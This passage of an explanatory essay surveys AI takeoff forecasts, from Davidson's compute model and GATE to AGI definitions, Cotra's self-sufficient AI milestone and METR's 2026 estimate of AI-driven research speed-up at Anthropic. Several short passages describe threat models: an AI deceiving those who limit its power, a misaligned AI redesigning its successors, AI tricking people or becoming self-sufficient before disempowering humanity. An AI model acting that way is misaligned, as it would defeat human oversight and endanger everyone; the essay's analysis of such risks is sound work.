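The speed-up can exceed the minimum because a company can run far more AIs on the automated tasks than it had people doing them. How much this helps depends on how much the remaining human tasks delay the work. Under Davidson's guess about that delay, the maximum speed-up is the cube of the minimum, so automating half the tasks makes the work two to eight times as fast.

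A simplified version of the model, which Davidson put in a footnote, shows what this does to takeoff. It uses only the minimum speed-up and assumes that each additional task requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. If *f* is the share of tasks still to automate, then

time without AI's help ∝ *f*

time with AI's help ∝ *f*² ÷ 2

At the 20% starting point, *f* is 0.8, so AI's help makes takeoff 0.8 ÷ 0.32 = 2.5 times as fast. The full simulation gave almost the same ratio.

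The simplified version can also show how much the starting line matters. The figures below are scaled to Davidson's three-year median:

| Takeoff starts when AI could automate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 5% of tasks | 4.2 years |
| 20% of tasks | 3 years |
| 50% of tasks | 1.2 years |
| 80% of tasks | about 2 months |

All four rows describe the same future, counted from different points.

A different gap, by contrast, means a different future. In Davidson's simpler calculation, companies cover one tenfold step by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, and the remaining steps go by at about 0.4 a year. Dividing by 2.5 then gives a rough allowance for AI's help:

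| Gap | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10,000-fold | 7.5 | 3 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.5 | 5 |

(The fuller simulation put the middle row at 12 and 5 years.)

The model also quantifies the claim that a gradual takeoff brings AGI forward if the difficulty of building it is fixed. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ computing operations with the algorithms of 2020, which was Davidson's median guess. With a 10,000-fold gap, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10³². With a 100-fold gap, it reaches that mark only at 10³⁴, so researchers have much less help from AI in getting from 10³² to 10³⁴. When Davidson varied the gap, shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

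Bio Anchors, Cotra's earlier forecast, left out most of the work that AI would do before AGI. If AGI takes 10³⁶ operations and the gap is 10,000-fold, Davidson's model moves the date from 2050 to 2044, mainly because it counts that work. Davidson also thought that AI could partly make up for a lack of training by thinking for longer. Having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best had helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

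### What has replaced the 2023 numbers

Those dates are now history. Davidson's original interactive model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* put in newer data from the research group Epoch AI, which showed about 12-fold growth. At a steady rate, the time to cross a 10,000-fold gap is

log 10,000 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 10 years

log 10,000 ÷ log 12 ≈ 3.7 years

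before counting any speed-up from AI. With the new figures, the model's average date for full automation of the economy was 2030, and its central scenario had it in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario said 2026, which is almost over.

Davidson had also expected investors to "wake up" to AI's potential in about 2034, but this happened many years earlier. By late 2026, forecasters such as the AI Futures Project could use the acceleration measured at Anthropic to estimate an effect that Davidson had to guess. Estimates of the gap are harder to update because nobody has crossed it yet.

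The model would have some weaknesses even with perfect data. It assumes that the methods in use when it was published would eventually produce AGI given enough effective compute, so it does not account for the new kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. Davidson put the probability of a large jump in AI progress around human level at only about 6%.

#### Ability without impact

The model also measures what AI could automate. In the simulations, companies use each new ability as soon as they have it, and output growth speeds up well before AI can do everything. The median time for world output to double is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away and 0.7 years when it is one year away. These medians come from different runs, so they don't describe a single future. Such growth is close to the line between slow and fast in Christiano's output test,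 even though the model has no sudden jumps.

Real companies take longer to adopt new technology than the model assumes. Davidson therefore expected a much shorter gap than the model implies between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone, and he thought the deadly AI might even come first. In a related post, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year. The calculation supports both Christiano's view that progress will be continuous and Kokotajlo's warning that economic output could be a poor indicator of approaching danger.

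### When better software feeds on itself

Building chip factories takes years, but a company can install a better algorithm almost at once. In a *software-only intelligence explosion*, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. In 2023, Davidson estimated a roughly 65% chance that a temporary one would happen after AGI.

In a talk at Anthropic that September, Davidson explained the idea using the example of a single AI researcher that writes three papers in three months. The discoveries in those papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easy discoveries are gone. If it takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down.

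Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for Forethought, examine when this happens. The condition can be written with a single number:

*r* = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of total research effort so far

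If *r* is above 1, software progress accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^(1/*r*), so

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI takes one month, a pace that Davidson's 2023 report describes as likely or even slow. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

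| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (eight papers) | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 6 months |
| 2.4 (four papers) | 33% shorter | 3 months |

The 1.25 comes from Davidson's 2023 report, which fitted it to rough historical data on research spending and software progress. Epoch AI's data on image-recognition algorithms suggested a value very slightly above 1. Davidson called that evidence super noisy, and it covered only one narrow task, with humans doing the research, so the true figure for AGI could easily be above or below 1.

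The situation could still be dangerous with *r* below the line. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software doubles five or six times in the first year, compared with about once a year under human researchers. Davidson's main concern in the talk was a year in which software progress ran ten times as fast as usual. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in a year, but starting from a system that can already do all the research at a leading AI company.

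#### Experiments need chips

AI researchers learn largely by running experiments, which require chips. Millions of automated researchers might produce brilliant ideas and then wait weeks for experimental results. Davidson considered this the strongest objection to a software explosion. Some economists told him that other inputs would become the bottleneck. In an extreme version of their view, no amount of thinking could make progress more than two or three times as fast.

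The objection changes the condition itself, because comparing *r* with 1 assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Suppose that doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^*a*. Progress then accelerates only if

*a* × *r* > 1

If *r* is only slightly above 1, a modest bottleneck can make each doubling take longer than the last. With an *r* of 1.25, *a* has to be above 0.8 to avoid this, so doubling the number of AIs must increase research output by at least 74%. If a shortage of chips kept the increase to 50%, the doublings would slow down.

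Davidson thought AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. They could catch subtle bugs before an experiment starts, monitor it constantly, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and spend weeks studying the results. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no large experiments. More efficient algorithms should also reduce the compute that some experiments need, so the same number of chips can run more of them.

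Training each new model from scratch also takes months. But a company whose algorithms are improving 10,000-fold could train for one month instead of three and still have a model with more than 3,000 times the effective compute. This reply assumes that the algorithms are already improving very quickly, so it answers the training delay better than the shortage of experiments.

The objection also matters less once AI can increase the supply of chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, adds feedback loops in which AI designs better chips and produces more of them. In Davidson's 2023 estimates, each doubling of total hardware research had led to about five doublings of computation per dollar, far above the level needed for acceleration. But factories have to make the new chips before anyone can use them, so an explosion that depended on new chips would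 be slower than one in software alone and easier for outsiders to notice.

### GATE and the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) shares many components with Davidson's model but focuses more on the economy. Its main results include world output, the growth rate of that output and the share of tasks AI has automated. It doesn't estimate how long a takeoff between two levels of AI ability would take.

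GATE links three calculations in a loop. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Automation then raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. GATE has its own compute gap, and the share of tasks that AI can do rises in equal amounts with each tenfold step across it:

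share automated = starting share + remaining share × (steps crossed ÷ steps in the gap)

If AI starts out able to do 10% of tasks and has crossed two of the four steps in the gap, it can now do 10% + 90% × 2/4 = 55% of them.

The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted GATE's default forecast that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027. One reason the figure is so high is that GATE gives every investment decision to an ideal planner who knows what AI will be able to do and wants to maximise people's consumption over time. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the default planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Actual investment in 2025 and 2026 was far lower, so the 23% shows what such a planner might achieve and isn't a sensible forecast for 2027.

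Epoch AI also ran GATE with more realistic obstacles. In these runs, investors were unsure how far automation would go and undervalued research that benefited others, and workers who lost their tasks to AI couldn't move to new ones. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, fast enough to double in about six years, and growth became explosive around full automation. If this is right, people should see a historic boom while AI still can't do most of the economy's work, much as Christiano predicted.

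But GATE leaves out the delays that Yudkowsky thought would keep growth normal until the end. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that a model without regulatory, legal and social friction can't show what to expect if there is no takeoff, which it considers the most interesting question. GATE also overstates growth by assuming that AI can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment. Omitting progress in technologies other than AI has the opposite effect, but these errors don't necessarily cancel out.

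### Whether research or ordinary work comes first

That last omission means GATE can produce explosive growth without AI inventing new drugs or materials. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explained why in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, and thought it could follow once AI can flexibly replace human labour across a wide range of tasks. Normally an economy that doubles its machines can't also double its workers, so each additional machine adds less output. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the economy can double both its machines and its labour, and reinvest the output in more machines.

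On this argument, most of AI's economic value comes from broad automation rather than from automating research. Davidson's figures also support this. A fifth of the world's cognitive work was worth about $10 trillion a year, while AI companies spent about $20 billion a year on software research. Replacing all those researchers would have saved only a five-hundredth as much as automating that fifth of cognitive work.

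This doesn't show that broad automation will come first. Automating AI research would save salaries, but it would matter more for how much sooner it could deliver everything else. A company with limited chips might therefore earn more in the long run by using its best AI to build a better one than by renting it out for other work, such as accounting. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy, so that AI might be doing 40% of the research tasks by the time it could do 20% of all tasks. If research instead needs nearly every skill that other office jobs need, AI that can take over research could take over most office work at about the same time.

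In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned that their prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The same warning applies to the software explosion, for which there is even less historical data.

The order matters for risk work because it determines who will have warning of the danger. If broad automation comes first, governments will have jobs figures, tax receipts and years of accidents to learn from. If automated AI research comes first, people trying to reduce the risk will need to know how quickly a few companies' own software is improving, which those companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

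## 2025 to early 2026: AGI is replaced by separate milestones

Davidson's model and GATE measure AI's progress by the share of tasks it can do, but real systems were hard to place on that scale. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and run code while working through a problem. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, called it a "jagged AGI", and others saw only a marginal improvement.

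Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor tried to explain the disagreement in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They imagined a much more competent AI with the same design as o3. Although language models play chess badly, it would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. But it would learn nothing from experience without retraining. If one person helped it work out how to use a new software library, the next person would have to give it the same help. It would arguably be AGI if that only means beating humans at a wide range of tasks. It would fail Chollet's definition, which requires picking up new skills, and Hassabis's, which requires every cognitive ability that humans have.

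The argument resumed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The policy writer Dean Ball said that the model basically met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, because the model couldn't even run a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which would explain why they could beat experts at one-off tasks but fail at long projects. People whose definition of AGI doesn't require these abilities could reasonably announce that it had arrived, while others had to guess when somebody would work out how to build them, and ten years wasn't an absurd guess.

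### Sixty-nine years from one change of wording

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, randomly assigned each researcher to estimate when unaided machines would be able to perform either every *task* or every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

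Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. In all three of the surveys it was much later:

| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

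Nobody is sure why, but researchers may have pictured a task as something narrow and well specified, or as mental work only. The examples may also have influenced them. The occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which it expected to take longer to automate than the tasks group expected for any of its sample tasks. And only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

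Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI, so the gap must come almost entirely from the questions. This makes it clearer evidence of the effect of wording than a dispute between pundits, who may disagree about the technology itself. The gap also makes both medians less credible, since people with settled views about the future wouldn't change their answer by 69 years because a question said "occupation" instead of "task". The way researchers were asked for a date also mattered. Those who gave the probability of reaching the "every task" milestone by a certain year implied a date about 20 years later than those who named the year in which it would reach a certain probability.

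### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think a better definition would help. They argued that AGI isn't a milestone, because nothing in particular would follow if a company announced that it had built AGI. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could miss the explosion, and the bomb affected the war almost at once. They expected AGI to pass unnoticed and have no immediate effect on the world.

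Their main reason was slow adoption. Before a new ability changes the economy, somebody has to turn it into products, workers have to learn to use them, companies have to reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable for how long that growth lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason for AI to be different, so they thought a lead of a few months over China would matter little in a process that takes decades.

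Slow adoption is also a problem for OpenAI's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. As AI makes some work cheap, people move to work it can't yet do, so the work AI has to outperform humans at keeps changing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, Cotra gave the example of tracking the share of open software issues on GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can fix a certain kind of bug, programmers use it for every bug of that kind, and the issues still open are the ones it can't fix. The share could stay low however good the AI became.

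Laboratory tests also can't show whether an AI meets such a definition. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't allow this, in which case no AI could do the whole job, whatever its abilities.

In a separate argument about catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI under control at any level of capability by limiting its power, and that companies have strong business reasons to do so. *Capability* is how well an AI solves the tasks people give it, and *power* is how far it can change its surroundings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also as ordering materials and directing people, which is power, because it can do so only if somebody allows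 it.

This argument is weaker than the one about adoption because it assumes that an AI has only the power people choose to give it. Yudkowsky and others worry about an AI clever enough to take more, perhaps by deceiving the people who are supposed to limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor try to answer that worry in a longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, but the distinction between capability and power doesn't answer it by itself.

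### Companies that adopt their own tools

Cotra replied to the adoption argument by saying that Narayanan was asking when AI would replace the *last* job, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. She was asking when AI would first have an explosive effect somewhere, which those institutions can't delay. In their debate she described a future in which companies use AI almost entirely to develop better AI. They would sell just enough to keep investors interested and wouldn't bother to perfect a personal assistant, because better AI would make one much easier to build. Outsiders would then feel most of the effects late and all at once.

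In Planned Obsolescence, she doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry isn't a heavily regulated consumer business, and its companies were already automating as much of their own research as they could. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could take over that work itself.

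Narayanan answered that the outside world limits how fast AI can be developed, as well as how fast it can be sold. An AI that books travel has to learn from bookings that go wrong, and few people want to be the customers it learns on. He thought this explained why AI was more useful for writing research reports than for shopping, since a mistake in a report does little harm.

Cotra suspected that AI lacked only one or two general abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once it had them, it might become reliable at many kinds of work without practising each one. If so, the unevenness in AI's abilities that made definitions of AGI diverge could disappear quite suddenly, and AI could meet several definitions at about the same time.

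Narayanan said he would change his mind if an AI learned a real-world skill, such as planning weddings, mostly in the laboratory, or if a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. Cotra asked what he would think if he could see inside the AI companies and found AI doing the work of team leaders and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence against much of his position, and he supported rules that would let outsiders see whether this was happening.

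He could also imagine a particular ability justifying drastic action. Cotra asked about a trial showing that AI could help random high school students make smallpox. Narayanan preferred to control the materials and check who was buying them, but he accepted that some version of a pause on AI development might be warranted if it would really keep the ability away from attackers. So he did not object to thresholds that could be measured and tied to a specific harm.

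Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that they could be wrong about AI that builds better AI. They doubted that it could speed up progress without limit, because AI research also depends on computing power, real-world data and researchers not all chasing the same fashionable ideas. But if it did, the effects might be sudden, so they wanted early warning systems. They pointed out that a date for AGI would not work as a warning, since AGI could come well before or well after AI that builds better AI.

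Cotra's reply doesn't refute their forecast for the wider economy, but it does show that slow adoption of AI in hospitals would not prevent a software-only intelligence explosion. Narayanan's speed limit could prevent one only if it also applied to AI research. That is harder to argue for AI research than for travel booking, because a company can run failed experiments on its own computers without upsetting customers.

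### A score for AGI

Some researchers still thought AGI needed a better test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard theory of human intelligence, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. It scored ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

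| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

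The zeros for storing memories cover tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation or a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving a model enormous amounts of text to read at once, and hide its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. They don't accept such workarounds as evidence of general ability. By that standard, the imagined successor to o3 wouldn't count as good at chess just because it could download a chess engine.

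The total rose by 30 points in two years, so at the same pace the remaining 43 would take about three more years. But none of the rise came from storing memories, and the total doesn't indicate when that will improve. The choice of weights matters far less than the decision to add the abilities up. GPT-5's total would be 52% if storing memories counted double and 63% if it didn't count at all. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and a score based only on the weakest ability would have given GPT-5 zero. They acknowledge that an AI could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results.

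*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves it unclear whether an AI that performs only when prompted qualifies. This is a large omission for risk work, because an AI that answers questions well poses different dangers from one that acts on its own initiative.

The score also isn't meant to track AI's value to the economy. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. They also list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI:

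- Pandemic AI could design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks.
- Self-Sustaining AI could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI could do all of AI research and development without people.
- Replacement AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply than humans, including physical work.

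So even a perfect test for AGI would only show when AI had caught up with an educated adult, not when it would reach any of these milestones. That is interesting, but it isn't a danger people can prepare for.

### Speed of learning as a replacement

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose giving up on generality altogether in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans aren't general, and only seem so because people judge themselves by the tasks they evolved to handle. Humans didn't evolve to play chess, for example, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player in history.

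Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do and learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring it by how quickly it learns something new, instead of testing an endless list of skills. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. However, the theorem covers all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern to learn. Real tasks have a lot in common,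 so the theorem is a poor argument against a general system for real work.

Speed of learning is sensible to measure, since Chollet, Cotra and Byrnes all think it is close to what AI has been missing. But the proposal is unfinished as a milestone, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't define which tasks are useful or say how fast an AI would have to learn to qualify.

### Naming the danger first

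Toner instead asked what people were using the word AGI for. She compared the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single place from far away. By 2026 AI was inside the cloud. It had passed some people's definitions of AGI but was well short of others', so the word no longer indicated any particular direction.

Toner found that people had been using "AGI" for two purposes. One was to say that AI still had a long way to go. For that she suggested "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", which is just as vague but still far enough off to be useful. One reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing too.

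The other job was to predict a great change, and Toner's advice for this was to name a specific milestone. By that advice, people who fear an intelligence explosion should forecast fully automated AI research, and those who fear massive, irreversible job losses should forecast AI as adaptable as a human. People who worry that AI could dispense with humanity should forecast when AI could be supplied with electricity and chips without human help. Toner also listed AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which would change how people ought to treat it, though tests of what AI can do might never settle whether that milestone has been reached.

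#### AI that could outlive humanity

Cotra's main proposal in Planned Obsolescence is *self-sufficient AI*, a population of AIs and the machines that support them that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of AGI in 2025.

The bar is high. At first the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. Later they would need robots to repair power stations, mine very pure quartz, make it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings for the chips. They would have to find substitutes when raw materials ran short and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what humans have discovered.

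She chose the milestone because an AI that wants to survive would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would soon shut down too. Forecasters can also use the milestone to spot trouble early, by asking what a rebellious AI would do this year to depend less on people and then watching for signs of it.

Self-sufficiency depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be capable of running a power station while humans still do the work, and if all humans died, it might not be able to build the robots it needed in time. Cotra regards this dependence as an advantage of the milestone. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their operations as soon as they can, so anyone who gives a much later date because they expect slow adoption really disagrees with her about the future. In January 2026, she thought a self-sufficient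 AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

Some dangers would come before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra notes that AI could take control of the world while still relying on humans for physical work, or could trick or force people into building what it needs. There may also be a long period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are essential. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking safety measures. AI could also help a terrorist start a pandemic without being self-sufficient.

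#### Years of progress per year

A forecaster's date for self-sufficient AI shows whether they expect AI to transform the physical world, which a date for AGI often doesn't show. In a follow-up in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observed that even people who weren't very worried about extinction now expected AGI within ten years, or five, or thought it was already here. She suspected that they still disagreed with people who were worried about the timeline for what would happen after AGI.

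She proposed comparing people's views by how fast they expect physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, to advance. If in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, how many years of progress, at the pace of the last 20 years or so, would the fields make in each calendar year?

On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes in that time, but then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until it has also automated the factories that supply its chips and power, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science might speed up progress modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

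This difference determines how much a lead in AI is worth:

technological lead = lead in time × years of progress per year

Cotra sketched the three views as graphs. The rates below are invented, and each stays constant for the six months:

| View | Years of progress per calendar year | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1.5 | 9 months |
| Slow | 20 | 10 years |
| Fast | 500 | 250 years |

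A country with weapons nine months ahead of its rivals' would have an advantage, but one with weapons 250 years ahead could probably do as it liked. Narayanan and Kapoor's indifference to a lead of a few months makes sense in the top row but would be disastrous in the bottom row.

Unlike world output, this measure doesn't depend on how many people buy the new technology. But it would give little warning of a fast takeoff, since physical technology would hardly change until AI was already superhuman. Cotra chose it to show how a takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies. They would need to know what was happening inside those companies to see a takeoff coming.

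#### Five stages of automation

The AI Futures Project's milestones follow that inside story. In the documentation for its December 2025 model, the project wrote that it "basically" abandons the term AGI in favour of more precise concepts. However, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still has charts labelled AGI, where the label means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | What its date is for |
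|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | When automated coding starts to shorten the time left to prepare |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | When an AI with bad aims could take over the design of its successors |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | It is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one | When AI research may be moving too fast for humans to follow |
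| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | When AI could replace nearly all white-collar workers |
| Artificial superintelligence | It is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | When humans might be unable to regain control |

The project is most explicit about the danger of a Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this milestone in 2027 and warn that companies aren't on track to align such an AI. They warn that letting a misaligned one improve itself would put humanity in an extremely bad position, and they think China could probably steal the recipe for training it. The dangers in the table for the Automated Coder, the Superintelligent AI Researcher and superintelligence follow from those milestones'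 places in the model.

The first two definitions compare AI working alone with humans working alone. A company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI might still get the most done with both, so engineers could still contribute after AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The project's forecasters set a higher bar in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which they wrote for an earlier scenario. It was about a "superhuman coder" that could do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Comparisons between the old and new dates for automated coding have to allow for this difference.

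"Twice as far above" also has an exact meaning. The project measures researchers in standard deviations from the median, so

AI's score = top researcher's score + 2 × top researcher's score = 3 × top researcher's score

If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a level about one person in 740 reaches, the Superintelligent AI Researcher is nine standard deviations above it. Roughly one person in nine quintillion would be that good. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the definition relies on hypothetical recruits from parallel Earths.

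The project defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI through a thought experiment in which an AI is placed in the present-day economy with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The AI qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, even if it lacks the computing power to do them all at once. Using today's jobs addresses the objection that the kinds of work considered valuable change over time. But nobody can run the experiment, so forecasters will have to judge from indirect evidence whether an AI would pass.

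Separate milestones with fixed definitions make it easier to see how timelines and takeoff speed are related. In the December 2025 model, AI sped up its own progress at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast in 17% of simulated futures. The figure was 35% among futures in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027. Short timelines and fast takeoffs therefore tended to go together, the reverse of what happens when people merely lower the bar for AGI. Part of this link comes from the model's assumption that an AI that quickly gets better at coding will also quickly get better at choosing experiments. Only evidence from AI companies' own research can show whether real AI does both.

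## 2026: AI speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, made public on November 5, 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

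In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in an unpublished version, where it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR read that version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

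### What METR saw at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists roughly fifteen interviews with staff, along with internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, but it did learn when each one became available to most employees. This matters because a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

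In METR's published measurement, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', and METR couldn't say which. Most of the team settled on about two and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them.

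#### A jump or a new trend

Part of the rise might also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the unreleased models made that view much less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

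There may have been both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph without Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well. The distinction matters for forecasting because a steeper slope keeps adding extra progress every month, while a jump might not recur. METR also warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

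#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part when progress first picked up in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

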